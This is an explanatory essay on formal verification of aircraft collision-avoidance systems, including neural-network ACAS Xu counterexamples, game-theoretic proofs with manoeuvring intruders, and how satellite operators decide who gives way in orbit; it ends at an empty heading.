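The program starts from every possible collision and works backwards. A collision here means the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and at the same altitude. Bak and Tran divided these situations into 1,267,200 groups, according to the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings, the last advisory, and whether the aircraft were level with each other or converging in altitude. For each group, the program works out where the aircraft must have been one second earlier. It keeps only the positions from which the network would have given the advisory that led to the collision, then goes back another second.

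If no positions are left, that group of collisions can't happen. If the program traces the collisions back to a distance of more than 60,760 feet, where the networks are not yet active, it has found an encounter that starts normally and ends in a collision.

To make this manageable, Bak and Tran round the networks' inputs. In the first attempt, they rounded positions to steps of 500 feet, speeds to steps of 100 feet per second and headings to steps of 1.5 degrees. All situations that round to the same values get the same advisory, so the program only has to run the network once for each set of rounded values. The method doesn't require analysing individual neurons and would work for a network of any size or type, as long as it has few inputs.

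A collision in the rounded version might not happen with the original networks, so the program replays each collision from its starting point without rounding. If the aircraft miss each other, it halves one of the rounding steps and searches again. Bak and Tran prove that this process eventually either shows that the rounded version is safe or finds a collision that happens with the original networks.

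### How the networks cause collisions

The first search over the full range of speeds found collisions with the original networks, usually within a minute. Bak and Tran trace four of them in detail, two from this search and two from later searches over narrower ranges of speeds:

| Ownship's speed (feet per second) | Intruder's speed (feet per second) | Altitudes | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
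| 140 | 1,113 | Same | The network advises a turn as soon as the intruder is in range, but the aircraft still collide |
| 114 | 1,100 | Same | The network turns the ownship back into the intruder's path |
| 964 | 1,198 | Converging | The network keeps advising right turns until the end |
| 111 | 390 | Same | The advice jumps from "weak left" to "strong right" about 17 seconds before the collision |

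The second case is the most worrying. The intruder approaches from behind at about 650 knots, while the ownship flies at 68. The ownship is to one side of the intruder's path and moving further away from it. Given the starting positions and speeds in the paper, the two would pass about 4,250 feet apart if both flew straight. But when the intruder is still about 54,500 feet away, the network advises a weak right turn, back towards the intruder's path. It repeats this advice every second for 47 seconds, then alternates between weak and strong right turns, and the aircraft end up 254 feet apart.

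This is what EUROCONTROL calls an induced risk, and Bak and Tran warn that a good overall score in simulations can hide it.

For the first case, the paper suggests a longer detection range, so that the ownship can start turning earlier. Choosing a better manoeuvre might also work. The network gives weak right turns for the first 36 seconds, and the ownship ends up flying in almost the same direction as an intruder eight times as fast. Under the paper's assumptions, a strong left turn for 30 seconds, followed by straight flight, would have left a gap of more than 5,000 feet, so the network had enough time to avoid the intruder.

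In the third case, the aircraft end up 498.5 feet apart, which only just meets the definition of a collision. Bak and Tran judge from a plot of the encounter that the ownship could have avoided the collision by not turning right in the last few seconds.

The fourth case probably results from how the networks receive the intruder's direction, as an angle from −180 to 180 degrees. When an intruder directly behind the ownship drifts slightly from one side to the other, the angle jumps from one end of this range to the other. The advice changed at exactly this point. For their HorizontalCAS networks, Julian and Kochenderfer instead gave the intruder's position as distances ahead and to the side, which don't jump. They chose this to get tighter calculations, but it would also remove this fault.

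### A proof for fast aircraft

In many of the collisions, the ownship was slow and the intruder fast. Bak and Tran therefore limited the ownship's speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, while the intruder could still fly at any speed up to 1,200. They also rounded more finely, in steps of 250 feet and 50 feet per second. Running on a server with 128 virtual processors, the program checked 3.7 million groups of collisions in about 32 minutes and found that none could happen.

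The proof fails just below that range. With the ownship between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, the rounded version was no longer safe, and after further refinement the program found the collision at 964.1 feet per second with the original network. Limiting the intruder to low speeds instead didn't prevent collisions, since one occurred with the intruder at 390 feet per second.

1,000 feet per second is about 590 knots, which is faster than airliners normally cruise and far faster than most drones can fly. So the proof covers a part of the speed range that few unmanned aircraft will use.

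The proof also applies only to the version with rounded inputs. It doesn't rule out the original network giving different advice at a point between two rounded values. One solution would be to install the rounding step on the aircraft, so that the system in flight is the one that Bak and Tran verified. They suggest that this could make certification easier, but would usually make performance slightly worse. The network would then behave like a large lookup table again, but without taking up as much memory as one.

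The program also checks the distance between the aircraft only once a second. Two aircraft closing head-on at 2,000 feet per second can cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone in half a second. Bak and Tran note that known techniques could extend the analysis to the moments between checks.

The proof assumes that the intruder flies straight, which is its most important limit for two interacting systems. If two drones both carried the rounded networks and flew at 1,100 feet per second, each would encounter an intruder that turns. The proof would then apply to neither drone, so it doesn't show that their turns would be compatible.

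Bak and Tran also ran their method with the two fixed speeds that Julian and Kochenderfer had used. It proved the rounded version of the ACAS Xu networks safe in about a minute, or little more than two hours of processor time even if all 128 virtual processors were busy throughout. The HorizontalCAS proof took 227 hours of processor time. But Julian and Kochenderfer verified their networks without rounding, and their retrained version allows for small variations in how both aircraft fly.

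### What random simulations miss

The networks' developers had tested them in 1.5 million simulated encounters, with realistic manoeuvres and sensor errors, and found a near mid-air collision probability of about one in 10,000. Those tests did not show whether the sensor errors or the networks caused the failures. The collisions Bak and Tran found happen with perfect sensors and perfect flying, so the networks must cause at least some failures.

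To see whether simulation would have found the same collisions, Bak and Tran ran batches of 1.5 million random encounters under the assumptions of their proof. They ran 100 batches with the aircraft at the same altitude and 100 with the aircraft converging in altitude:

| | Same altitude | Converging in altitude |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of unsafe encounters per batch | 17.07 | 0.07 |
| Equivalent to one in | 88,000 | 21 million |
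| Fastest ownship in any unsafe simulated encounter | 452 feet per second | 343 feet per second |
| Fastest ownship in a collision found by searching backwards | 882 feet per second | 964 feet per second |

In the unsafe simulated encounters at the same altitude, the ownship flew at an average of 133 feet per second and the intruder at 998. (One sentence in the paper mistakenly swaps these speeds.) The slowest intruder in these encounters flew at 928 feet per second, but the backward search found a collision with an intruder flying at 390. Someone who relied on the simulations could easily have concluded, wrongly, that the networks were safe whenever the ownship flew faster than 500 feet per second, or whenever the intruder flew slower than 900.

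The result for converging aircraft is even more misleading. Batches of 1.5 million encounters had an average of 0.07 unsafe ones, so a researcher who ran only one batch would have had about a 93% chance of seeing no failures.

These rates don't predict how often the networks would fail in real traffic, because Bak and Tran drew speeds and directions evenly from the whole range, and few real encounters involve a drone at 68 knots and an aircraft at 650. Simulations based on recorded traffic give better estimates of how often a failure will happen, and they can include manoeuvring intruders and faulty sensors, but the backward search is better for showing whether a failure can happen at all, and why. A designer needs both, since a fault that is rare in today's traffic could become common if drones fly in new places.

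### Closed-loop verification in 2026

A separate annual competition covers closed-loop verification. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, compare four programs on twelve problems, including one based on VerticalCAS. The ownship starts 129 to 133 feet above a level intruder and is descending towards it, 25 seconds before they would meet. It has to stay more than 100 feet away vertically for the next ten seconds. The pilot follows each advisory with either a middling acceleration or the least helpful one allowed:

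| Initial descent (feet per second) | Middling response | Least helpful response |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | Proved | Proved |
| 22.5 | Proved | Violated |
| 25.5 | Violated | Violated |
| 28.5 | Violated | Violated |

Three programs were run on the problem, one of them only with the middling response. They gave the same answer in every case that more than one of them covered. Each answer took less than half a second.

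We can learn little about the network from the violations at 25.5 and 28.5 feet per second. An ownship that starts 129 feet above the intruder and descends at 25.5 feet per second will be only 99.5 feet above it after two seconds, whatever the network advises, even if the pilot immediately pulls up as hard as the rules of the problem allow. The aircraft are also still 23 seconds apart horizontally at that point, so this isn't yet a near mid-air collision.

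The programs' results on all twelve problems were essentially the same as in 2025, although one program was much faster on several of them. The networks are still small, with at most a thousand neurons each, and some problems remain unsolved. The VerticalCAS problem is much narrower than what Julian and Kochenderfer proved in 2019. It starts from a band of altitudes 4 feet wide and covers ten seconds, whereas their proof allowed the intruder to start anywhere up to 3,000 feet above or below and had no time limit.

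## What can be proved when the other aircraft also makes its own decisions?

Bak and Tran's proof for the ACAS Xu networks assumes that the intruder flies in a straight line. Researchers have found two ways to drop this assumption. Some let the intruder do anything within its physical limits and prove that the ownship can still avoid it. Others assume that every aircraft follows the same rules and prove that the rules keep them all apart. Both kinds of proof exist for systems designed by hand. When both aircraft run neural networks, the results so far cover much smaller problems.

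### Safe regions

The proofs about manoeuvring intruders build on earlier work about intruders that fly straight. In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015), Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues checked ACAS X while the FAA was still developing it. For each advisory, they worked out a safe region, the set of positions and speeds from which following that advisory always prevents a near mid-air collision.

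Take an ownship that is flying level when ACAS X advises it to climb at 1,500 feet per minute. The designers expect the pilot to accelerate upwards at a quarter of gravity or more. The slowest acceptable climb therefore reaches 25 feet per second after about 3 seconds, then continues in a straight line, and the ownship will always be on or above this path. The advisory is safe if, at every moment *t*, an ownship on this path would be more than 500 feet from the intruder horizontally or more than 100 feet above it:

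|*r* − *r*v*t*| > 500 or *h*n(*t*) − *h* > 100

Here *r* is the horizontal distance at the start, *r*v is the closing speed and *h* is the intruder's starting height above the ownship. *h*n(*t*) is how much height the slowest acceptable climb gains on the intruder in *t* seconds. If the intruder flies level, the gain is about 461 feet after 20 seconds. So if the aircraft are 20 seconds from coming within 500 feet horizontally, the climb is safe as long as the intruder starts less than 361 feet above the ownship.

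Jeannin and colleagues used KeYmaera, a program that checks each step of a proof, to show that no near mid-air collision can happen if every advisory satisfies its safe-region condition. The pilot can follow the advisory in any way, because a faster climb only takes the ownship further above the path. The proof also extends to pilots who take several seconds to respond. But the proof assumes perfect sensors, an ownship that doesn't turn and an intruder with constant speed and direction, so it doesn't cover an intruder responding to its own avoidance system.

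### Comparing the regions with the ACAS X table

Jeannin and colleagues studied a development version whose table covers 648.6 billion combinations of inputs. They compared the advisory for each combination with the safe regions. For a pilot who takes three seconds to react, they found 15.2 billion counterexamples (2.3%), in which the table's advisory was not provably safe but another advisory was.

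The remaining 97.7% includes situations in which no advisory passed the test, for example because the aircraft were already too close, so the share of the table proved safe is smaller. Jeannin and colleagues' *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (2016) counts these situations separately for about 196 billion combinations in which ACAS X had not yet advised a manoeuvre. Depending on the assumed delay and acceleration, 10 to 13 billion had no provably safe advisory and about 15 billion were counterexamples. That leaves 85% to 87% in which the table's advisory was provably safe.

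In one counterexample, the aircraft are 4,000 feet apart and will meet head-on in 20 seconds. The intruder is 600 feet higher and descending at 1,500 feet per minute, while the ownship is climbing at 1,980. If both kept their vertical speeds, they would reach the same altitude while still about 1,900 feet apart, and the ownship would pass about 560 feet above the intruder. But ACAS X advises the ownship "do not climb". The ownship levels off after gaining another 68 feet, the intruder descends towards it, and they pass about 32 feet apart.

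The ACAS X team had independently found this behaviour in simulations and was already correcting it. In a very similar case, the main cause was an inaccurate estimate of when the aircraft would meet.

Many other counterexamples were less serious because ACAS X could still correct them with a later advisory. The researchers introduced a weaker standard, "safeable", for advisories that are either safe or leave time for a later one to restore safety. This standard reduced the number of counterexamples from about 15 billion to between 32 million and 899 million.

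The comparison is a very thorough test rather than a proof, because ACAS X interpolates between the stored points and Jeannin and colleagues checked only the points. They also left out the step that coordinates advisories between two equipped aircraft. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) later used the same regions to check the VerticalCAS networks exhaustively, again only against intruders in level flight.

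### An encounter as a game

Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, let the intruder manoeuvre. They model the encounter as a hybrid game, in which two players make separate decisions while their aircraft move continuously. When the intruder can climb and descend, the moves come in this order:

1. ACAS X issues an advisory that satisfies the safe-region condition.
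2. The ownship chooses a vertical acceleration, knowing the advisory but not what the intruder will do.
3. The intruder chooses its own vertical acceleration.
4. Both aircraft fly on for any length of time. The intruder can change its acceleration as often as it likes before the ownship's next turn.
5. The game returns to the first step, where ACAS X can issue a new advisory.

This order deliberately favours the intruder. ACAS X tracks an intruder's position and speed but not its acceleration, so the ownship's pilot can't count on seeing a change in acceleration as it happens. A winning strategy is a rule for the ownship's choices that prevents a near mid-air collision whatever the intruder does. A confused pilot might accidentally fly as if trying to collide, though Cleaveland and colleagues don't expect real pilots to do so on purpose.

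The result depends on three accelerations. The least that counts as following an advisory is *a*lo, usually a quarter of gravity. The intruder's limit is *c*, and the ownship's is *a*max. Slightly simplified, the theorem is:

(*a*max ≥ *a*lo + *c*) ∧ *R* → [game] (|*r*| > 500 ∨ |*h*| > 100)

*R* means that the ownship starts in the safe region for some advisory, and *r* and *h* are now the horizontal and vertical distances at any moment of the game. In words, if the ownship starts in a safe region and can out-accelerate the intruder by at least *a*lo, it has a strategy that always prevents a near mid-air collision.

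After an advisory to climb, the ownship accelerates upwards at *a*lo + *c*. The intruder can cancel at most *c* of this, so the ownship's upward acceleration relative to the intruder is still at least *a*lo, as it would be if the intruder were flying straight. Once the ownship's climb speed relative to the intruder reaches the advised speed, it keeps accelerating at *c* so that the intruder can't reduce that relative speed.

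This theorem requires more of the pilot than the earlier one. Jeannin and colleagues proved that every way of following a safe advisory works if the intruder flies straight. For an intruder that manoeuvres, Cleaveland and colleagues proved only that at least one way works, so the pilot or autopilot has to fly one that does.

The model also limits acceleration but not vertical speed. Suppose both aircraft start level and the intruder accelerates upwards at a quarter of gravity for 20 seconds. The strategy gives a gap of about 461 feet, but by then the ownship is climbing at about 11,000 feet per minute and the intruder at about 9,700, which is faster than airliners can climb. In practice, an intruder with a higher maximum rate of climb could catch up with the ownship even if it accelerated more slowly.

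### Why the ownship has to be more manoeuvrable

If the intruder can accelerate harder than the ownship, no strategy prevents a collision in every case. When they start at the same height, the intruder can match the ownship's every move and stay level with it until they collide. A large initial gap might still save the ownship, but the intruder can shrink it by 200 feet in 20 seconds with an acceleration advantage of just 1 foot per second squared.

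This guarantee can fail when both aircraft rely on it. Suppose the proof for each aircraft assumes that the other will accelerate at no more than *c*. Each aircraft then follows the winning strategy and accelerates at *a*lo + *c*, which is more than the other's proof assumes. If they start at the same height and both receive an advisory to climb, they climb together and collide. Both proofs are valid, but each aircraft's strategy violates the assumption in the other's proof.

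One aircraft could allow for the other's stronger response only if it could accelerate even harder, so two identical aircraft can't both do this.

Cleaveland and colleagues prove their results for three classes of model:

| Class | What an advisory has to achieve | What the intruder can do | Time to check each proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite time | Safety for ever, even without another advisory | Fly straight, change vertical speed, or change horizontal closing speed | 18 to 35 seconds |
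| Bounded time | Safety for a fixed period | Fly straight or change vertical speed | 2 to 5 minutes |
| Safeable | Safety for a fixed period, then a further advisory that is safe for ever | Fly straight or change vertical speed | 23 to 30 minutes |

The infinite-time models would force ACAS X to issue strong advisories too early and too often, and pilots might start to ignore them. The safeable models are closer to how ACAS X works, since it often starts with a mild advisory and strengthens it later. The bounded-time models are mainly a step towards the safeable models. No model lets the intruder change both its vertical speed and its horizontal closing speed in the same encounter, or turn round and chase the ownship.

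In the safeable model with a manoeuvring intruder, the ownship can also respond during an advisory if the intruder starts to cancel out the ownship's climb. But a later advisory may reverse the ownship's direction, so the proof needs an upper limit on how hard the ownship accelerates, *a*up, as well as a lower limit, *a*lo. The proof requires *a*up > *a*lo + 2*c*. Cleaveland and colleagues give half of gravity as the usual value of *a*up, so *c* would have to be less than an eighth of gravity. A pilot following an ordinary ACAS X advisory accelerates at a quarter of gravity, so with these values the proof doesn't cover an intruder that is obeying its own ACAS X. A higher *a*up would let the proof cover such an intruder, but it would shrink the region in which an advisory counts as safe.

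### Many aircraft under one set of rules

In *Formal Verification of Distributed Aircraft Controllers*, Loos, Renshaw and Platzer proved that any number of cooperating aircraft at the same altitude can avoid each other by turning. Each aircraft flies at a constant speed and reserves a disc of airspace big enough to circle in. When two discs are about to come closer than a minimum distance *p*, both aircraft start to circle and their discs stop moving. Each aircraft only has to stay inside its own disc to remain at least *p* away from every other aircraft.

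The size of the disc depends on the tightest circle an aircraft can fly. At 200 feet per second and 3 degrees of turn per second, that circle has a radius of about 3,800 feet. In the version called Big Disc, the disc has twice this radius and is centred on the aircraft. With *p* at 500 feet, two such aircraft would start circling when they were about 15,800 feet apart.

In the version called Small Discs, the disc is only as big as the circle and lies to one side of the aircraft. Two aircraft with their discs on their outer sides can pass within 500 feet of each other without circling. However, an aircraft that has to circle has less freedom, because it must follow the edge of its disc exactly. An aircraft can also move its disc to its other side, but if two do so at the same moment, their new discs may overlap. The proof assumes that they take turns and relies on a standard method for ordering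 decisions to ensure this.

The proofs hold only while every aircraft follows the rules, but the rules leave many choices open, such as when to turn and which way to circle. Loos and colleagues proved that every combination of permitted choices is safe, so developers could write different controllers and rely on the same proof. They could do much the same with the coordinated sets of manoeuvres that Narkawicz and Muñoz studied.

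If one aircraft ignores the rules, the proof no longer guarantees the safety of the others. An aircraft circling in a fixed disc could be easier to hit than one free to leave. The theorems also cover only safety, so they would still hold if two aircraft circled forever without reaching their destinations.

### When both aircraft run neural networks

A neural network makes the other aircraft's behaviour definite but hard to analyse. *Verifying Strategic Abilities of Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2020) studied an encounter in which both aircraft use VerticalCAS, the simplified system that Julian and Kochenderfer had verified against a level intruder. Each aircraft has nine networks, one for each possible previous advisory, each with seven hidden layers of 45 neurons. The networks issue an advisory every second, and each pilot then chooses between two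 accelerations.

At the start, the ownship is descending at 5 feet per second, the intruder is climbing at the same speed, and they are 25 seconds from meeting. The researchers' program checks whether the ownship's pilot can get the aircraft more than 100 feet apart vertically after a given number of seconds, whatever the intruder's pilot does. The answer depended on the starting heights, and so did the time the program took with its most far-reaching method:

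| Seconds ahead | Intruder 30 feet below | Intruder 10 feet above | Intruder 50 feet above | Intruder 90 feet above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 seconds | 0.08 seconds | 0.05 seconds | 0.04 seconds |
| 3 | 303 seconds | 994 seconds | 0.67 seconds | 0.85 seconds |
| 5 | Over an hour | Over an hour | 9.6 seconds | 9.2 seconds |

Two other methods were faster on some of the shorter checks but finished none that extended four or five seconds ahead. Five seconds is only a fifth of the 25-second encounter. Two pilots with two options each have four joint choices per second, so there are up to 1,024 possible sequences in five seconds and about a quadrillion in 25.

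Akintunde and colleagues required the ownship's plan to work against any choice by the other pilot. In *Finite-horizon Equilibria for Neuro-symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2022), Yan, Santos and colleagues gave each pilot a separate goal and looked for equilibria, in which neither pilot can do better by changing strategy alone. On the same two-aircraft system, they found that equilibrium strategies reached a safe separation sooner than would be expected from an analysis that treats the intruder as an opponent.

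An equilibrium is a much weaker assurance than a winning strategy, because it depends on what the other pilot does. There can also be several equilibria, and two pilots who aim for different ones can still collide. Yan and colleagues choose the equilibrium with the highest total reward and assume both sides can see the full situation. They also study correlated equilibria, in which each side receives a recommended action from a shared signal and neither gains by ignoring it.

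Some equilibria are also bad for everyone. In the researchers' parking example, an algorithm that optimised one step at a time sent one car to collect a bonus and the other to the nearest space. The first car then ran out of time to park. When the algorithm optimised over the whole period, both cars parked.

*Collision Avoidance Verification of Multiagent Systems with Learned Policies* (2024) returns to proofs of safety and searches backwards from a collision, as Bak and Tran did. Here the region to avoid also moves, because a network controls the other agent too. Searching forwards worked badly even for safe controllers, because it calculates a range of positions that each agent might reach, and these ranges can overlap even if the agents never meet. One test used two agents with a network trained to imitate the reciprocal velocity method, in which each robot makes half the correction. For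 larger groups, the program checks each pair separately, and the researchers tested it on systems of up to ten agents.

*Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell, 2024) reduces questions about any number of agents to questions about a limited number, and tests this on a social dilemma game about guarding. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) extends verification to agents that remember earlier observations. Its method can handle properties with no time limit, such as "the agents never collide".

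These methods are still far from covering realistic encounters between independently trained systems. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026), which covers policies learned by trial and error, lists multi-agent systems and long time horizons among the main challenges.

### Spare room or trust

In Cleaveland and colleagues' analysis, cooperation reduces the acceleration the ownship needs. Against an intruder that might accelerate at *c* in either direction, a climbing ownship needs an acceleration of *a*lo + *c*. If the intruder promises not to accelerate upwards, the ownship needs only *a*lo, because the gap then grows at least as fast as it would if the intruder didn't accelerate at all. The TCAS message "do not pass above" is a request for a similar promise. Two identical aircraft can both keep such promises, one not to accelerate upwards and the other not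 to accelerate downwards, but they can't each be more manoeuvrable than the other.

The saving disappears if the other aircraft doesn't manoeuvre as promised, as happened at Überlingen. An ownship that can accelerate only at *a*lo can't respond more strongly if the intruder climbs after all. Cooperative rules can also need a lot of space. Big Disc needs miles because its manoeuvre is a full circle.

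A worst-case proof holds whatever the other developer's software does, as long as the value of *c* is correct. For a known type of airliner, the airframe sets a limit that no software can exceed. For an unfamiliar drone, the ownship may have to rely on an estimate, and a cautious estimate could require more acceleration than the ownship can produce.

The two approaches can share one model. In Cleaveland and colleagues' bounded-time and safeable models with a manoeuvring intruder, the ownship estimates how hard the intruder will accelerate before choosing its response. The estimate can be the intruder's physical limit, a lower limit both sides agree on, or one the ownship announces as a requirement. The last two resemble an assume-guarantee contract, in which a component is guaranteed to behave in a certain way as long as its surroundings meet stated conditions.

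If the intruder exceeds the estimate, the ownship can notice and change its strategy. That would let aircraft cooperate in ordinary encounters and fall back on a stronger manoeuvre when cooperation fails. But the winning strategies that Cleaveland and colleagues prove use the physical limit from the start. Their proofs leave open how late an ownship could discover that the intruder had exceeded the estimate and still have room to escape.

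## What changes when each side wants the other to give way?

In aviation, a detour is so minor compared with a collision that it hardly matters who gives way. It matters more if giving way means a large loss, or if two operators meet thousands of times and the same one always has to move. Each side then has a reason to wait for the other to give way, or to insist on the rule that favors it.

### Hold or yield

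Game theorists call the simplest version of this problem chicken. Two agents, A and B, are on course to collide. Each chooses whether to hold its course or yield, without knowing what the other will choose. Yielding costs 1, and a collision costs each agent 100:

| | B holds | B yields |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds** | −100 each | A: 0, B: −1 |
| **A yields** | A: −1, B: 0 | −1 each |

If A knew that B would hold, A would yield, because losing 1 is better than losing 100. If A knew that B would yield, A would hold and lose nothing. So there are two equilibria in which one agent holds and the other yields. Both are safe, but each agent prefers the one in which the other yields.

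There is also an equilibrium in which both agents choose at random. Suppose B holds with probability *q*. A then loses 100*q* on average by holding, and exactly 1 by yielding. A has no reason to prefer either only if these are equal:

100*q* = 1, so *q* = 0.01

The same calculation applies to B, so each agent holds 1% of the time. They collide once in 10,000 encounters, and in 98% of encounters both yield although only one needed to. Each loses 1 on average, which is no better than always yielding.

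If each agent loses *c* by yielding and *L* in a collision, each refuses to yield with probability *c*/*L*, and they collide with probability (*c*/*L*)². With *L* at 100, raising *c* from 1 to 10 increases collisions from one in 10,000 encounters to one in 100. When *c* reaches 50, the agents collide in a quarter of their encounters, even though a collision is still the worst outcome for both.

### A shared coin

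Now suppose both agents see the same coin toss before they choose. If it lands heads, A yields and B holds. If it lands tails, they swap. They never collide and never both yield, so each loses 0.5 on average, half as much as before.

Nobody has to enforce this. An agent whose turn it is to yield expects the other to hold, so it would lose 100 instead of 1 if it held too, while an agent whose turn it is to hold expects the other to yield, so it would lose 1 instead of nothing if it also yielded. The economist Robert Aumann described this kind of arrangement, called a correlated equilibrium, in 1974. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) regard a fair coin that both sides can see as the most reasonable solution to symmetric games like this one.

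The agent that holds needs to trust the other to yield. If the other fails to yield with probability *e*, the expected loss from holding is 100*e*, so holding is worthwhile only if *e* is below 1%. Airline pilots fail to follow their TCAS advisories much more often than that.

The coin doesn't have to be fair either. If A had to yield on 80% of flips, A would lose 0.8 on average and B 0.2, and still neither would gain by ignoring the result. So two rivals can agree they need a shared signal and still argue about which signal to use.

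### Opposite conventions

Identification numbers can replace the coin. Suppose one developer builds agents that follow the convention "lower number holds", and another developer chooses "higher number holds". When their agents meet, this happens:

| | First agent has the lower number | First agent has the higher number |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent ("lower number holds")** | Holds | Yields |
| **Second agent ("higher number holds")** | Holds | Yields |
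| **Result** | −100 each | −1 each |

The two agents make the same choice every time. If each is equally likely to have the lower number, each loses 50.5 on average, about fifty times as much as two agents that have no convention and choose at random.

Neither developer would discover this by testing an agent against copies of itself. In those tests, one agent always holds and the other always yields, so both conventions appear to work every time.

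### When priority is worth having

TCAS breaks ties with a fixed number, the aircraft's transponder address. Both aircraft manoeuvre regardless of which has the lower address, so airlines would gain practically nothing from having the lower one and have no reason to object.

In the hold-or-yield game, the agent with the losing number loses 1,000 over 1,000 encounters, while the other loses nothing. The losing agent's developer would have good reason to ask for a different number, campaign for the opposite rule or fake the number.

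Rules based on a physical property also favour one side. *Exploring the Effectiveness of Maneuvering Guidelines for Space Traffic Management*, a study of right-of-way rules for satellites, compared making the lighter satellite move with making the heavier one move. Making the lighter one move shared the manoeuvres more evenly among operators and used less fuel overall. But a company whose satellites are all light might still prefer the rule that moves the heavier one.

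### Who moves in orbit

On 2 September 2019, the European Space Agency (ESA) moved its wind-measuring satellite Aeolus out of the way of Starlink 44, one of the first 60 satellites in SpaceX's internet constellation. According to ESA (2019), US tracking data had shown a possible collision about a week earlier. ESA contacted SpaceX on Wednesday 28 August, and within a day SpaceX replied that it had no plan to act. On Thursday evening, the estimated probability of a collision passed 1 in 10,000, the level at which ESA moves its satellites. By Sunday it had risen to around 1 in 1,000, and ESA sent the commands to raise Aeolus by 350 metres.

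The headline of Associated Press' *European Space Agency blinks in game of cosmic chicken* (2019) presents this as a contest of nerves, which seems unfair to both sides. SpaceX probably replied before the risk had reached ESA's threshold, and ESA's head of space safety said that no one was at fault. The reply also helped ESA plan its manoeuvre, because ESA then knew that the Starlink satellite would stay on its predicted path.

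Still, if one side announces that it won't yield and can't take that back, the other side's best response is to yield. This gives both sides a reason to announce first, and if they do so at the same moment, they collide.

NASA and SpaceX avoided such a race by deciding in advance who moves. Under their 2021 *Nonreimbursable Space Act Agreement*, Starlink satellites move and NASA's satellites keep to their planned paths, "to ensure the parties do not inadvertently maneuver into one another". If a fault prevents a Starlink satellite from moving, NASA may have to move its own. NASA also tries to give at least eight hours' notice of emergency changes to a satellite's path. Neither side pays the other, so SpaceX bears the cost of its own manoeuvres.

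### Two fleets that both steer themselves

An agreement like this is harder to keep if both fleets manoeuvre automatically, as Hejduk, Miller and colleagues (2023) explain in *Conjunction Assessment and Deconfliction Paradigm for Co-located Satellite Constellations*. A Starlink satellite recalculates its path about every ten minutes, but the US military's screening service, which warns operators of close approaches, checks for them only every eight hours. Two such fleets can't learn each other's plans in time, so their satellites may dodge into each other. Even if one operator has promised to do all the avoiding, the other's satellite might make a routine correction at the same moment.

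The researchers, from NASA, SpaceX and other organisations, designed a faster screening service to solve this. At first they wanted it to accept a new flight plan only if the plan didn't conflict with any already on file. This first-come rule places the burden on whoever files next, even though it seems neutral. An operator could therefore leave more of the manoeuvring to others by updating its plans less often, which would make everyone's information worse.

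The researchers also considered a central authority that would choose the best satellite to move. Operators would have had to disclose confidential details of their fleets and accept the authority's decisions, which they thought was unrealistic across national borders.

They settled on a shared board that lists each risky approach with one of three labels:

- **None:** neither operator has taken a position.
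- **Claimed:** one operator has promised to move, and the other should try to stay on its planned path.
- **Refused:** one operator has said it won't move, perhaps because its satellite can't.

With the board, neither operator has to guess whether the other will move. But an operator can still refuse early and leave the other to move. The designers address this by keeping a record that the agencies licensing the satellites can audit afterwards. This may work well for operators who depend on those licences, but less well for others.

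Starling, a group of four small NASA satellites that plan their own manoeuvres, was the first fleet to try the system with Starlink. In March 2025, NASA reported that Starling had accepted responsibility for a close approach through SpaceX's screening service, then planned and flew the manoeuvre by itself. This showed that two automated fleets from different operators can agree on who moves. But the operators were partners in an experiment, so the test gives little evidence of whether rivals could agree when each wants the other to move.

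### The position in 2026

SpaceX's satellites still do most of the moving. In a report to the US communications regulator, SpaceX (2026) counted 207,152 avoidance manoeuvres in the six months to the end of May. Apart from cases covered by special agreements, other satellites moved to avoid Starlink satellites fewer than 20 times. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the first may include manoeuvres around objects that can't steer, but the imbalance is clearly very large.

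One reason is that SpaceX moves its satellites when the probability of a collision exceeds 3 in 10 million, whereas the usual threshold is 1 in 10,000. When the risk is between the two, SpaceX moves and the other operator sees no need to. *A collision probability is not permission to maneuver* (Oktenli, 2026) argues that crossing such a threshold shouldn't by itself trigger a manoeuvre, because the probability is an estimate that depends on the model and the tracking data. Operators can also disagree about the estimate (Carnegie Endowment, 2023).

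When another operator's satellite passes through Starlink's orbits on its way to a different altitude, SpaceX usually agrees to divide responsibility by time. The other satellite moves if the closest approach is still far off, and Starlink takes over as it nears. This leaves time for a second manoeuvre if the first fails or isn't enough, and prevents both satellites from moving at once.

Some operators don't take part in any arrangement. SpaceX complains that Chinese and Russian operators often share neither their flight plans nor their contact details. When it can't reach an operator, SpaceX moves its own satellite. Being unreachable therefore has the same effect as refusing early, because nobody can persuade an operator they can't contact.

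China has also complained, writing to the UN secretary-general in late 2021 about two incidents involving Starlink satellites and its space station, according to the Carnegie Endowment.

Unannounced manoeuvres are more dangerous than refusals to give way. SpaceX's *Stargaze* describes a case from late 2025 in which a Starlink satellite was due to pass about 9,000 metres from another satellite. Five hours before the pass, the other satellite manoeuvred without warning and cut the predicted distance to about 60 metres. SpaceX's tracking system detected the manoeuvre, and within an hour the Starlink satellite had planned how to avoid a possible collision.

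SatNews (2026) reports that SpaceX opened this tracking and screening service to all satellite operators for free on 25 August. Operators must submit their own flight plans to use it. Sayers (2026) notes in *SpaceXAI's Plan To Deal With Starlink Collisions Is Facing An International Obstacle* that the scheme depends on cooperation from rivals. They may hesitate to rely on a service run by the owner of the largest fleet.

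Another service, Satcat's *Rules of the Road*, assigns responsibility according to how well each satellite can manoeuvre, though operators can override the assignment. If a satellite avoids collisions automatically, Satcat assumes it will move. If both satellites do this, the assumption doesn't settle which of them should move.

### Who gives way at sea

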